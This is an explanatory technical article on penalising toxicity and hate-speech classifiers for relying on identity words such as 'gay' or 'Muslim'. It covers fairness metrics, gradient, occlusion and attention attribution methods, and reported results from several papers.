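# Penalising text classifiers for relying on identity words: gradient, occlusion and attention methods

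## How a classifier comes to treat an identity word as evidence

An attribution penalty is a term added to a text classifier's training objective to discourage the classifier from relying on certain words. Researchers have applied it mostly to classifiers that detect toxic comments or hate speech, which often score a harmless sentence as abusive merely because it mentions a social group. The penalised words are those that name or mark a group, such as "gay", "Muslim", "black" and "she". An attribution method gives each word in a text a number for its contribution to the prediction, and the penalty pushes the numbers for the group words towards zero during training.

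### What a toxicity classifier does

A toxicity classifier takes in a text and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the text is toxic. The operator picks a threshold, often 0.5, and deletes, hides or sends for human review any text that scores above it. Under a common definition from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a study at Jigsaw, Google's technology incubator, a toxic comment is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a discussion". Hate speech is a narrower category, which *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) defines as speech that attacks people, or promotes hate towards them, because of some aspect of their identity, such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation.

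The classifier learns from many thousands of comments that human raters have labelled as toxic or non-toxic, usually without giving reasons. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The model can reduce the loss by relying on any feature that correlates with the toxic label, whether or not a person would accept that feature as a reason for calling a comment toxic.

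Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network that processes short runs of neighbouring words, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. Only the last word differs, so it must account for the gap. The classifier's accuracy was 95.5%, which is decent by ordinary standards, but a model that called every comment non-toxic would reach about 90%, since fewer than one comment in ten was toxic.

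### Where the association comes from

Dixon and colleagues, who worked with the same Wikipedia comments, traced the problem to how often identity words appeared in toxic comments. In their 127,820 training comments, "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic ones and 0.5% of comments overall. For "homosexual" the figures were 0.8% and 0.2%. "Atheist" was about as common in toxic comments as in comments overall.

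In the training data, 9.7% of comments are toxic, but among comments containing "gay" the share is roughly 0.097 × 0.03 / 0.005, or 58%. A model based only on the presence of that word would therefore be right more often than wrong in calling the comment toxic. Ordinary training preserves this association because it is true of the dataset. The mistake is applying it to sentences like "I am gay", where the rest of the text gives no sign of abuse.

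The network can represent context, so in principle it could learn to tell the uses apart. Dixon and colleagues argue that it fails to because the data include too few harmless comments containing the word. On their account, the model is seldom wrong when it generalises from the toxic uses, so it gets no error signal that would make it learn the difference. They also found that toxic comments tend to be shorter, but length alone cannot explain the example above, because "I am straight" is just as short.

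Part of the skew arises because people who write abuse often aim it at particular groups. Another part comes from how researchers collect data. Offensive language makes up less than 3% of social media content, according to Yin and Zubiaga, so a random sample would contain very little of it. Dataset builders instead search for keywords, which may include slurs and terms for minorities, follow users they already know to be hateful, or collect posts from sites where abuse is common. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum where neutral uses of "black" are presumably rare. After they fine-tuned the language model BERT, it labelled a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans as hate speech, even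 though it had been pretrained on a large body of general text.

The pattern also appears outside Wikipedia. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, examined Civil Comments, a large collection of comments from news sites, and found that 14.9% of comments mentioning an identity were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest. The classifiers they trained on it flagged harmless comments as toxic two to three times as often when the comment mentioned an identity.

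The problem also occurs in deployed classifiers. It was clear in an early version of Jigsaw's Perspective API, which Reichert and colleagues call perhaps the most widely used toxicity classifier in industry. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) found that a later version still had the problem, but to a lesser degree. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) examined machine-written text and found the word "gay" in 4.1% of the passages Perspective flagged, compared with 0.7% of all passages. When one of the researchers read 50 of those flagged passages, 32% looked like false alarms, 34% were toxic and the rest were unclear.

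Perspective is shutting down, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Moderation has been shifting towards large language models, which an operator can prompt to judge whether a comment is toxic. According to *When to Invoke* (2026), these models' toxicity scores are still prone to bias, particularly when a comment mentions a demographic group.

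### Sensitive tokens, attribution and reliance

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A sensitive token names or marks a social group. Replacing one group's sensitive tokens in a text with another group's, and changing nothing else, produces a counterfactual text. For example, "I am straight" is a counterfactual text of "I am gay".

An attribution score is the number that an attribution method gives a token for its contribution to one prediction. Liu and Avci use a general definition in which a text with n input features gets a list of n such numbers. For "I am gay", the method they chose assigned most of the toxicity score to "gay". The score on a text's sensitive tokens is its sensitive-token attribution. If a text has several such tokens, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, take the score furthest from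 zero. They give this score the potentially confusing name "sensitive token reliance".

From here on, "reliance" means how much the model's output depends on a token, regardless of what any attribution method indicates. The fall in output from 0.915 to 0.085 when "straight" replaces "gay" is direct evidence of reliance. An attribution score estimates reliance, and different methods can give different estimates for the same model and sentence.

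The attribution penalty increases the training loss whenever the sensitive tokens get large attribution scores, so that the model has to rely on the rest of the text.

total loss = task loss + strength × penalty

The task loss measures how badly the predictions fit the raters' labels. The penalty grows with the sensitive-token attribution. The penalty strength, which papers write as λ or α, sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss. At zero, training proceeds as usual, but at very high values it may lower the attribution even when that makes correct predictions wrong.

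### Measuring unfairness

One way to check a classifier is to compare its output for a text with its outputs for the counterfactual texts. Wang and colleagues define a text's individual unfairness as the absolute difference between the probability the model gives its predicted label for that text and the average probability it gives the same label across the counterfactual texts. With two groups there is only one counterfactual text, so the individual unfairness for Liu and Avci's pair is |0.915 − 0.085| = 0.83, close to the maximum of 1.

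*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports a baseline model that gave "Some people are Muslim" a toxicity score of 0.46, "Some people are Jewish" 0.28 and "Some people are Christian" 0.04. Individual unfairness compares each sentence's score with the average of the other two. It is |0.46 − 0.16| = 0.30 for the first sentence but only |0.28 − 0.25| = 0.03 for the second, because one of the other sentences scores higher, the other scores lower, and the two differences nearly cancel. The paper's own measure averages the absolute differences instead and would give the second sentence 0.21. Low individual unfairness is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment when there are three groups than when there are two.

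The averages on real comments are far smaller than 0.83. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments and found a mean individual unfairness of 3.17 percentage points for race (black and white) and 0.66 for gender. For Qwen3-4B, a language model they prompted without fine-tuning, the figures were 2.55 and 2.41. Real comments usually contain more than three words, and most presumably give the model other evidence. Wang and colleagues also left out texts with slurs.

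Group disparity instead measures how much a classifier's error rate differs between texts about different groups. The error rate can be the false positive rate, which is the share of non-toxic texts that the classifier wrongly flags, or the false negative rate, which is the share of toxic texts that it misses. Wang and colleagues take the rate for each group, measure its distance from the average over groups, and add up the distances. If the false positive rate is 10% for texts about one group and 20% for texts about the other, the average is 15%, each group is 5 points away, and the disparity is 10 points. The disparity can depend on which error rate is used. Wang and colleagues' BERT model had a race disparity of 0.50 points in false positives and 10.04 points in false negatives.

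### Template sentences

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same skew, so a model that relies on "gay" may lose little accuracy on it. Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem by writing sentence templates and filling the gap with each of 51 identity terms. They labelled sentences such as "I am ___" and "___ people are just like everyone else" non-toxic, and sentences such as "I hate all ___" toxic. This produced about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, in which the identity term carries no information about the correct label.

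They summed up the results in two numbers, the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED):

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FNED = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates over all the template sentences, FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates over the sentences containing the term t, and the sum runs over all terms. If there were only three terms, with the same number of sentences each and false positive rates of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the overall rate would be 0.15 and the FPED would be 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.30. A classifier with the same error rates for every term scores zero, even if those rates are high.

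These sums grow with the number of terms and depend on the threshold, so comparing them across papers is risky. Liu and Avci report an FPED of 2.77 for their ordinary classifier, while Dixon and colleagues report 74.13 for theirs. A sum of 51 distances between rates that run from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 51, so the second figure must be on another scale, which the paper does not state. Comparisons within one paper are sound, but they still rely on template sentences that are short, blunt and written by a few people. Liu and Avci concede that these sentences may carry their writers' biases.

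All of these measures describe the model, but the harm depends on how people use it. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" too high. A site that deletes high-scoring comments would silence people who write about being gay. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same comments may appear sooner than others.

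### The usual alternatives

An attribution penalty competes with several simpler remedies.

- Word removal deletes the sensitive tokens from both training and test texts.
- Blindness, a close relative, replaces every sensitive token with the same placeholder, so that the model can tell that the text mentions a group but not which one.
- Balancing the data means adding or resampling examples until the sensitive tokens are no more common in toxic texts than other words are; Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, and their FPED fell from 74.13 to 52.94.
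- Counterfactual data augmentation adds counterfactual texts to the training data with their labels unchanged.
- Counterfactual logit pairing, which Garg and colleagues introduced, also adds a penalty to the loss, but on the difference between the model's outputs for a text and its counterfactual text, with no attribution method involved.

None of the standard methods that Wang and colleagues tried improved every fairness measure. Counterfactual data augmentation cut BERT's mean individual unfairness for race from 3.17 points to 0.50, but the disparity in false negatives rose from 10.04 points to 18.45. In Garg and colleagues' tests, blindness reduced the gap between counterfactual texts to zero by construction, but the average gap between identity terms in the share of toxic comments caught widened from 0.082 to 0.114. Their blind model also gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are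 straight" the same toxicity, 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag both harmless sentences.

An attribution penalty adds further uncertainty because it acts on the output of an explanation method. The attribution score on "gay" can fall while the model still uses the word in a way the method doesn't detect. The model can also stop using the word and still treat groups differently, because other words may carry the same information. Judging such a penalty therefore requires checking separately whether the attribution score on the sensitive tokens is low, whether the model's reliance on them is low, and whether its decisions are fair.

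## Three ways to score a word's contribution

These penalties use attribution scores from three families of methods. Gradient methods measure how the model's output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. Occlusion measures how the output changes when the word is missing. Attention methods use the weights the model places on the word's position. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, several of these methods would agree exactly, because a word contributes its value times its weight and removing it lowers the output by that amount. Neural networks are not linear, so the methods can disagree, and a penalty that lowers one score may not lower another.

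### Gradients

A network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of d numbers that it learns during training. In Liu and Avci's network d was 128. Words are discrete, but the numbers in an embedding can vary smoothly, which makes it possible to calculate how fast the output changes as each of them changes. Write xᵢ for the embedding of token i, x for the embeddings of the whole text and f(x) for the model's output, such as the toxicity probability. The plain gradient for token i is

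gᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

The gradient gᵢ is a vector with d entries. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains it as a first-order approximation, in which moving the embedding by a small amount Δ changes the output by roughly gᵢ · Δ, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A gradient near zero means that small changes to the embedding hardly affect the output. Swapping "gay" for "straight" is usually not a small change, so the gradient may be a poor guide to its effect.

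Input × gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself:

input × gradient = xᵢ · gᵢ

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate this product by analogy with linear models, where people routinely inspect each coefficient times the value of its feature. The product is also a rough estimate of how much the output would fall if the word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope at the actual text stayed constant as the embedding shrank.

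That assumption fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both the gradient and input × gradient give no credit to x, even though it is the only input.

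Some of this flatness comes from the classifier's last step, which converts the logit, an unbounded number, into a probability p between 0 and 1. This step multiplies every gradient by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.078 when p is 0.915 (the probability Liu and Avci's model gave "I am gay"), and 0.01 when p is 0.99. A word's gradient therefore shrinks as the prediction approaches certainty, even if that word caused the certainty. Taking the gradient of the logit instead removes this factor but not the flat regions inside the network. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tests the probability and logit gradients as separate methods.

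Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with flat regions by collecting gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual text and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. The multiplication is entry by entry, so each token again gets d numbers. In practice, an average over m evenly spaced points replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, also gives 20 to 300 and describes integrated gradients as still the most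 widely used method of its kind.

The main attraction is a property called completeness:

sum of all the scores = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is the sum of each input's gradient times that input's own rate of change, and integrating this over the path gives the total change in output. Completeness is also a practical check, because m is too small if the scores do not add up to the difference in outputs. Other paths from the baseline to the text also give complete scores, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles and have equal values.

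The baseline is harder to justify. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings for text. They concede that these do not correspond to any valid text, but argue that training tends to give less important words smaller embeddings, so zero is the natural limit for an unimportant word. Bastings and colleagues list alternatives, including the average embedding and the mask and unknown-word tokens. The papers also differ on what the model should output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues want an output close to zero, whereas Liu and Avci describe a baseline that leaves the model uncertain, which for a toxicity classifier would mean a probability near 0.5.

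The baseline can also be a counterfactual text, which changes what the scores measure. If the text is "I am gay" and the baseline is "I am straight", the embeddings of "I" and "am" are the same in both, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and these words score zero. By completeness, "gay" must then score 0.915 − 0.085 = 0.83, which is exactly the individual unfairness of the pair. With the all-zero baseline, "gay" instead gets a share of the difference between the sentence and an empty input, and the formula does not tie that share to the gap between the two groups.

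### From a vector to one number

A penalty needs one number per token, and the gradient methods give d of them. The individual entries are little use on their own because, as *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) points out, embedding dimensions have no interpretable meaning. For a vector v with entries v₁ to v_d, the common ways to combine them are

mean = (v₁ + … + v_d) / d

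L1 norm = |v₁| + … + |v_d|

L2 norm = √(v₁² + … + v_d²)

Positive and negative entries can cancel in the mean, whereas the norms ignore signs and are zero only if every entry is zero. For the vector (0.3, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1), the mean is 0, the L1 norm is 0.8 and the L2 norm is about 0.45. One researcher could therefore report that a word has no influence while another, using the same gradients, ranks it first.

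Whether the cancellation is an error depends on the method. For integrated gradients, the sum of a token's entries is its share of the change in output, and the mean is that sum divided by d. If the entries cancel, the token's net contribution along the path is zero. A norm loses completeness, but it registers a word whose large entries cancel. For input × gradient, the sum of the entrywise products is the dot product given above, so their mean also has a clear interpretation.

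The mean of a plain gradient is much harder to defend. It is proportional to how fast the output changes when all d numbers in the embedding rise by the same amount, a direction that has no connection to the word. The L2 norm of the gradient is easier to interpret because it is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves in any direction.

Signs also depend on which label the score refers to. The probability of "non-toxic" is one minus the probability of "toxic", so switching the label reverses the sign of every signed score but leaves the norms unchanged. A positive score for the toxic label means the word pushes the prediction towards toxicity. A norm is the same for a word that pushes towards toxicity and one that pushes equally hard away from it.

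The sign matters for a penalty because minimising a signed score directly would reward the model for making it as negative as possible, in effect treating "gay" as proof that a comment is harmless. Liu and Avci avoid this by summing the integrated gradients over a word's embedding and squaring the sum, which penalises both directions equally. Wang and colleagues instead penalise the L1 or L2 norm, which is stricter because it still penalises a word whose entries cancel out in Liu and Avci's sum.

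Papers define the "mean" score differently. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) averages the absolute values, which gives the L1 norm divided by d. Wang and colleagues average the signed values, but the penalty they pair with this score in training is the L1 norm. A zero L1 norm guarantees a zero signed mean, but not the reverse.

In experiments, Wang and colleagues found that mean scores were considerably worse than L2 scores from the same methods at detecting biased predictions. Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial words that determined the label and checked which methods ranked those words highest. According to *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022), which builds on that work, the L2 norm of the plain gradient was the most faithful for BERT.

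### Occlusion

Occlusion runs the model twice, with and without the word, and takes the difference:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

The result is already a single signed number, so there is nothing to combine. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, use a relative version, which measures how much the model's loss on the correct label, −log P, rises when the word is erased, as a fraction of the original loss. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the reported scores fit this description.) In one of their sentiment classifiers, "masterpiece" scored 104, meaning that erasing it raised the loss by 104 times its original size on average.

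Scores can also be negative. Li and colleagues give the example of a negative film review that praises one actor's "revelatory" performance. That word scored −0.90 because removing it cut the model's loss on the correct label by 90%. Their score measures whether a word helps or hurts accuracy, so it needs the correct label, unlike the simple difference in toxicity probability, which measures only whether the word changes the output.

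To score the text without a word, the user can delete the token, set its embedding to zero, or replace it with a token that stands for a masked or unknown word. Each option creates a different text, and the output may change partly because that text is sometimes odd. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about altered images, because a score may drop simply because the network saw nothing similar in training. Kennedy and colleagues use sampling and occlusion, a refinement that also varies the words around the sensitive token.

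Of the three families, occlusion is closest to reliance as defined earlier, because it changes the word and observes the output. It still does not measure unfairness. If "gay" and "straight" each raise a sentence's toxicity by 0.3 compared with a masked word, both have an occlusion score of 0.3, but the two sentences get the same output, so their individual unfairness is zero. If masking changes neither sentence's output, however, both outputs equal that of the same masked sentence and so equal each other. A penalty that brought occlusion to zero on both texts would therefore also remove the individual unfairness between them, provided that the masking covers every sensitive token that differs.

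### Attention

BERT and Qwen3-4B are transformers, networks that process a text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from positions in the layer below. The weights in that average, called attention weights, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Each layer computes several such averages in parallel, in units called heads, and researchers who want one score per word usually average the weights over the heads. A BERT classifier makes its prediction from a special marker at the start of the text. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) defines a word's raw attention score as the weight in the top layer from that marker's position to the word's position.

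By the top layer, the position that began as "gay" holds a mixture of information from the whole sentence, so attention to that position is not necessarily attention to that word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, found that the attention weights in a six-layer model were almost uniform above the third layer. They proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input words.

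Both begin with a correction. Each layer adds its input to its output, so part of the information at a position passes straight up without going through attention. To account for this, Abnar and Zuidema average the attention matrix W with the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout then multiplies the corrected matrices of all L layers:

rollout = A_L × A_(L−1) × … × A₁

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a connection. It multiplies the weights along each path from a word to the marker, then adds the products to get the word's score. Attention flow treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest connection, and a maximum-flow algorithm finds the most that all the paths together can carry from the word to the marker.

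A model with two layers, one head and two positions, the marker and "gay", shows the difference. In the top layer, the marker gives weight 0.4 to itself and 0.6 to "gay". In the bottom layer, the marker gives 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to "gay", while "gay" gives 0.4 to the marker and 0.6 to itself. The correction changes the marker's top-layer weights to 0.7 for itself and 0.3 for "gay". In the bottom layer, it changes the marker's weights to 0.6 for itself and 0.4 for "gay", and the weights of "gay" to 0.2 for the marker and 0.8 for itself. Two paths lead from the input word "gay" to the marker at the top.

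- Rollout gives 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52 for "gay" and 0.48 for the marker.
- Flow gives min(0.7, 0.4) + min(0.3, 0.8) = 0.70 for "gay" and, by the same calculation, 0.80 for the marker.

Raw attention gives "gay" a score of 0.60. Flow scores need not add up to 1, and in this example rollout and flow differ on which position matters more.

To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained their six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They compared each method's scores with those from blank-out, a form of occlusion that replaces each word with the token for unknown words. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation in the top layer was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also compared the scores with gradients on a compact BERT model trained for sentiment, a task closer to toxicity detection, and found correlations of 0.09,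 0.13 and 0.14 respectively. The improvement over raw attention may be large for some tasks and negligible for others.

None of the three attention scores has a sign or refers to a label. *AtMan* (2023) notes that rollout disregards the model's output distribution. The layer that turns the marker's final representation into a prediction comes after all the attention layers, so the same attention weights could occur in a model where "gay" raises the toxicity score, lowers it, or has no effect. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how information could spread through attention, not of what the network's internal states do. Researchers still dispute whether attention weights explain predictions.

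In models such as Qwen3-4B, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow will then favour words near the start of a text, and advise correcting for how many positions can attend to each word. Without this correction, "Muslim" could get a higher score as the first word of a comment than as the last, only because of its position.

### A case where the methods disagree

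The difference between local slopes and total effects is easiest to see with a single word. Let z go from 0, where the word is absent, to 1, where it is fully present, and suppose that the toxicity score along the way is

f(z) = 3z² − 2z³

The score rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Its slope is 6z − 6z², which is 1.5 at the midpoint and 0 at z = 1.

- The gradient at z = 1 is 0.
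- Input × gradient is 1 × 0 = 0.
- Integrated gradients is the integral of 6z − 6z² from 0 to 1, which is 1.
- Occlusion is f(1) − f(0) = 1.

The word accounts for the entire score, but the two methods that look only at the slope at z = 1 score its contribution as zero. A penalty on the squared gradient would also be zero here, as would the penalty's gradient with respect to the model's parameters, so applying it to this example would not reduce the model's reliance on the word.

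Integrated gradients can also miss it with too few points. With m points, the approximation in this example is 1 − 1/m², which gives 0.99 for ten points and 0.96 for five. With one point it gives 0, because that point is z = 1 and the method reduces to input × gradient.

The gradient can also be nonzero for a word that makes no difference to the final output. If the score were 4z − 4z², it would rise and then fall back to 0 at z = 1. Occlusion and integrated gradients would both give 0, but the slope at z = 1 would be −4, so a gradient penalty would push the model to change something that affects no actual text.

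This comparison excludes attention because the curve does not determine a word's attention weight. Two transformers could produce identical outputs for every text and still have different attention weights. Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion depend only on how the output varies with the input, so they would give both models the same scores.

Occlusion can miss the effect of two sensitive words when either alone is enough to produce the full score. Suppose the score is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, where each z is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. When both words are present, removing one leaves the score at 1, so each word's occlusion score is 0. Integrated gradients gives each word 0.5. Masking both words at once captures their full effect, because the score falls from 1 to 0. Wang and colleagues compute occlusion this way for their penalty, although their stated reason is to simplify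 the computation.

Such disagreements occur in trained models. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which, for a BERT sentiment classifier, the token "eastwood" scores highest of all tokens by the L2 norm of the gradient, lowest by input × gradient, and somewhere in the middle by integrated gradients. They say that a developer who suspected the model of associating names with a label would not know whether this example supported the suspicion.

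### What a penalty requires

A method that explains a finished model only has to produce scores. If the scores are used in a penalty, they must also be differentiable with respect to the model's weights, because training calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. They must be quick to compute too, because training recalculates them for every batch of examples. Ferreira and colleagues state the same two conditions, but consider memory as well as time.

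Attention weights meet both conditions easily, since the model computes them anyway. Occlusion requires extra runs of the model, but its score is a difference between ordinary outputs, which standard software can differentiate. Gradient methods are more awkward because their scores are already derivatives, so training needs second derivatives. Liu and Avci simplified this by treating the interpolated embeddings as constants when they differentiated the penalty, partly because the full second derivatives were slow to compute.

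Wang and colleagues measured the computing resources needed to produce each kind of score. They scored 200 comments from the race subset of Civil Comments, one at a time, on 80-gigabyte H100 graphics processors. The table gives the averages per comment.

| Method | BERT, seconds | BERT, GB | Qwen3-4B, seconds | Qwen3-4B, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.027 | 0.5 | 0.112 | 16.6 |
| Gradient | 0.026 | 0.6 | 0.237 | 19.6 |
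| Input × gradient | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.236 | 19.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 7.0 | 1.784 | 101.7 |
| Occlusion | 0.330 | 0.5 | 4.204 | 15.6 |
| DeepLift | 0.027 | 0.7 | 0.323 | 23.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.138 | 0.5 | 1.374 | 20.0 |
| DecompX | 0.074 | 7.2 | – | – |

Occlusion is the slowest because it runs the model again for every token, but it needs the least memory. Integrated gradients is faster but needs so much more memory that Qwen3-4B required two processors. The single row for attention does not cover attention flow. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation for rollout grows with the number of layers times the square of the text length, and for flow with the square of the number of layers times the fourth power of the length. For twelve layers and 100 tokens, the two expressions differ by a factor of 120,000. *AtMan* rules out flow for large language models for this reason.

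The times in the table are for explaining a model, and they change when the scores are used in training. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on 8,000 comments for five epochs, so it processed a comment 40,000 times. Scoring every token by occlusion, at 0.330 seconds per comment, would add about 3.7 hours, compared with 17 minutes for the gradient, though processing comments in batches would shorten both. Masking all sensitive tokens together reduces occlusion to one extra run per comment, whatever its length. Gradient penalties take longer than the times in the table, which leave out the second round of differentiation. Liu and Avci's small network trained in 1 minute without a penalty, 6 minutes with ten-point integrated gradients and 30 minutes with fifty points.

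Wang and colleagues did not use the last three methods in the table in their training experiments. DeepLift compares each unit's activity in the network with its activity on a baseline, and passes these differences back to the input in place of gradients. KernelSHAP runs the model on many versions of the text with different sets of words masked, then fits a linear model to the outputs. DecompX splits the network's internal representations into parts that come from each input token and carries these parts through all the layers.

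Wang and colleagues left out DeepLift and KernelSHAP because they are not easily differentiable. DeepLift is about as fast as the plain gradient on BERT, so speed cannot have been the obstacle. For KernelSHAP, the amount of computation would also be a problem, since training would have to differentiate through every masked run. *AtMan* puts the number of runs for such methods at several hundred thousand, but Wang and colleagues' 1.374 seconds per comment is only possible with far fewer. Ferreira and colleagues used DecompX to analyse models but not to train them. On long film reviews, it was too slow or ran out of memory, even with only two texts at a time.

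Integrated gradients is differentiable, but it takes so much computation that Wang and colleagues trained with it only on BERT and only for race.

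## Penalties built from gradients

Gradient penalties are older than the work on identity words. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed one for any task where a person can mark the features a model should ignore, whether pixels, measurements or words. Their loss has three terms:

loss = task loss + λ₁ Σ (A_nd × ∂sₙ/∂x_nd)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

sₙ = Σₖ log pₙₖ

Here x_nd is feature d of example n, and pₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. A_nd is 1 if someone has marked the feature as irrelevant to that example, and 0 otherwise. The middle term is the attribution penalty, with strength λ₁. It squares the plain gradient of s on the marked features and ignores the others. The last term is a common way to keep the weights θ small.

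Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients on irrelevant features rather than enlarge those on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the features marked as irrelevant, because annotators may mark features wrongly.

They summed the log probabilities over classes because this worked slightly better in practice. With two classes, if z is the logit and p the probability of "toxic", the sum is s = log p + log(1 − p), and its gradient is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of z. The factor is zero at p = 0.5, −0.83 at p = 0.915 and −0.98 at p = 0.99. The penalty is therefore close to full strength on confident predictions, where the gradient of the probability shrinks, but it is zero when the model gives both classes equal probability.

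None of their tests concerned social bias. In one, they added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on images without squares. Penalising the gradients on the squares raised the score to about 96%. In another test, on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, they penalised whichever features earlier models had relied on, not words that a person had picked. They mention fairness only as a possible application.

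### Integrated gradients with a target of zero

Liu and Avci brought the idea to identity words two years later. They considered plain gradients an inaccurate explanation and used integrated gradients instead:

loss = task loss + λ Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

The score aᵢ is the integrated gradient of the toxicity probability for token i, and tᵢ is a target that the user sets. The target is 0 for identity words. For every other word, it equals the word's current score, so the word adds nothing to the loss. Training follows these steps for each batch of comments:

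1. Run the classifier on the comments and compute the task loss.
2. Calculate the integrated gradients with 50 points on the path, and add up the 128 entries for each token.
3. Square the scores of the identity words, multiply by λ, add the result to the task loss and update the weights.

They tried penalty strengths from 1 to 10⁸ in powers of ten and chose 10⁶, which gave the best F1 on a development set. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the model flags.

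The classifier was the small convolutional network described earlier, trained on 95,692 Wikipedia comments. Its filters covered two, three or four words at a time, and it learned its embeddings from random starting values. Liu and Avci compared the penalty with ordinary training, with blindness and with reweighting, which multiplied the loss by ten on comments containing identity words. They also trained a finished classifier for two more epochs with the penalty. The table gives averages over five runs. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one.

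| Training | F1, all comments | F1, comments with identity words | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Reweighting | 0.739 | 0.704 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Blindness | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added afterwards | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

On the template sentences, the penalty removed almost all of the disparity between identity terms. The toxicity score of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, and that of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144, so the individual unfairness of the pair fell from 0.83 to 0.003. Blindness reduces both disparities to zero by construction, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. Liu and Avci suggest that the shared placeholder discards information the model could have used, whereas the penalty only discourages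 the model from using it.

Reweighting made the classifier rely even more on the identity words. The mean attribution score of "gay" on the test set rose from 0.272 to 0.353, and that of "homosexual" from 0.085 to 0.388. With the penalty, both scores rounded to 0.000.

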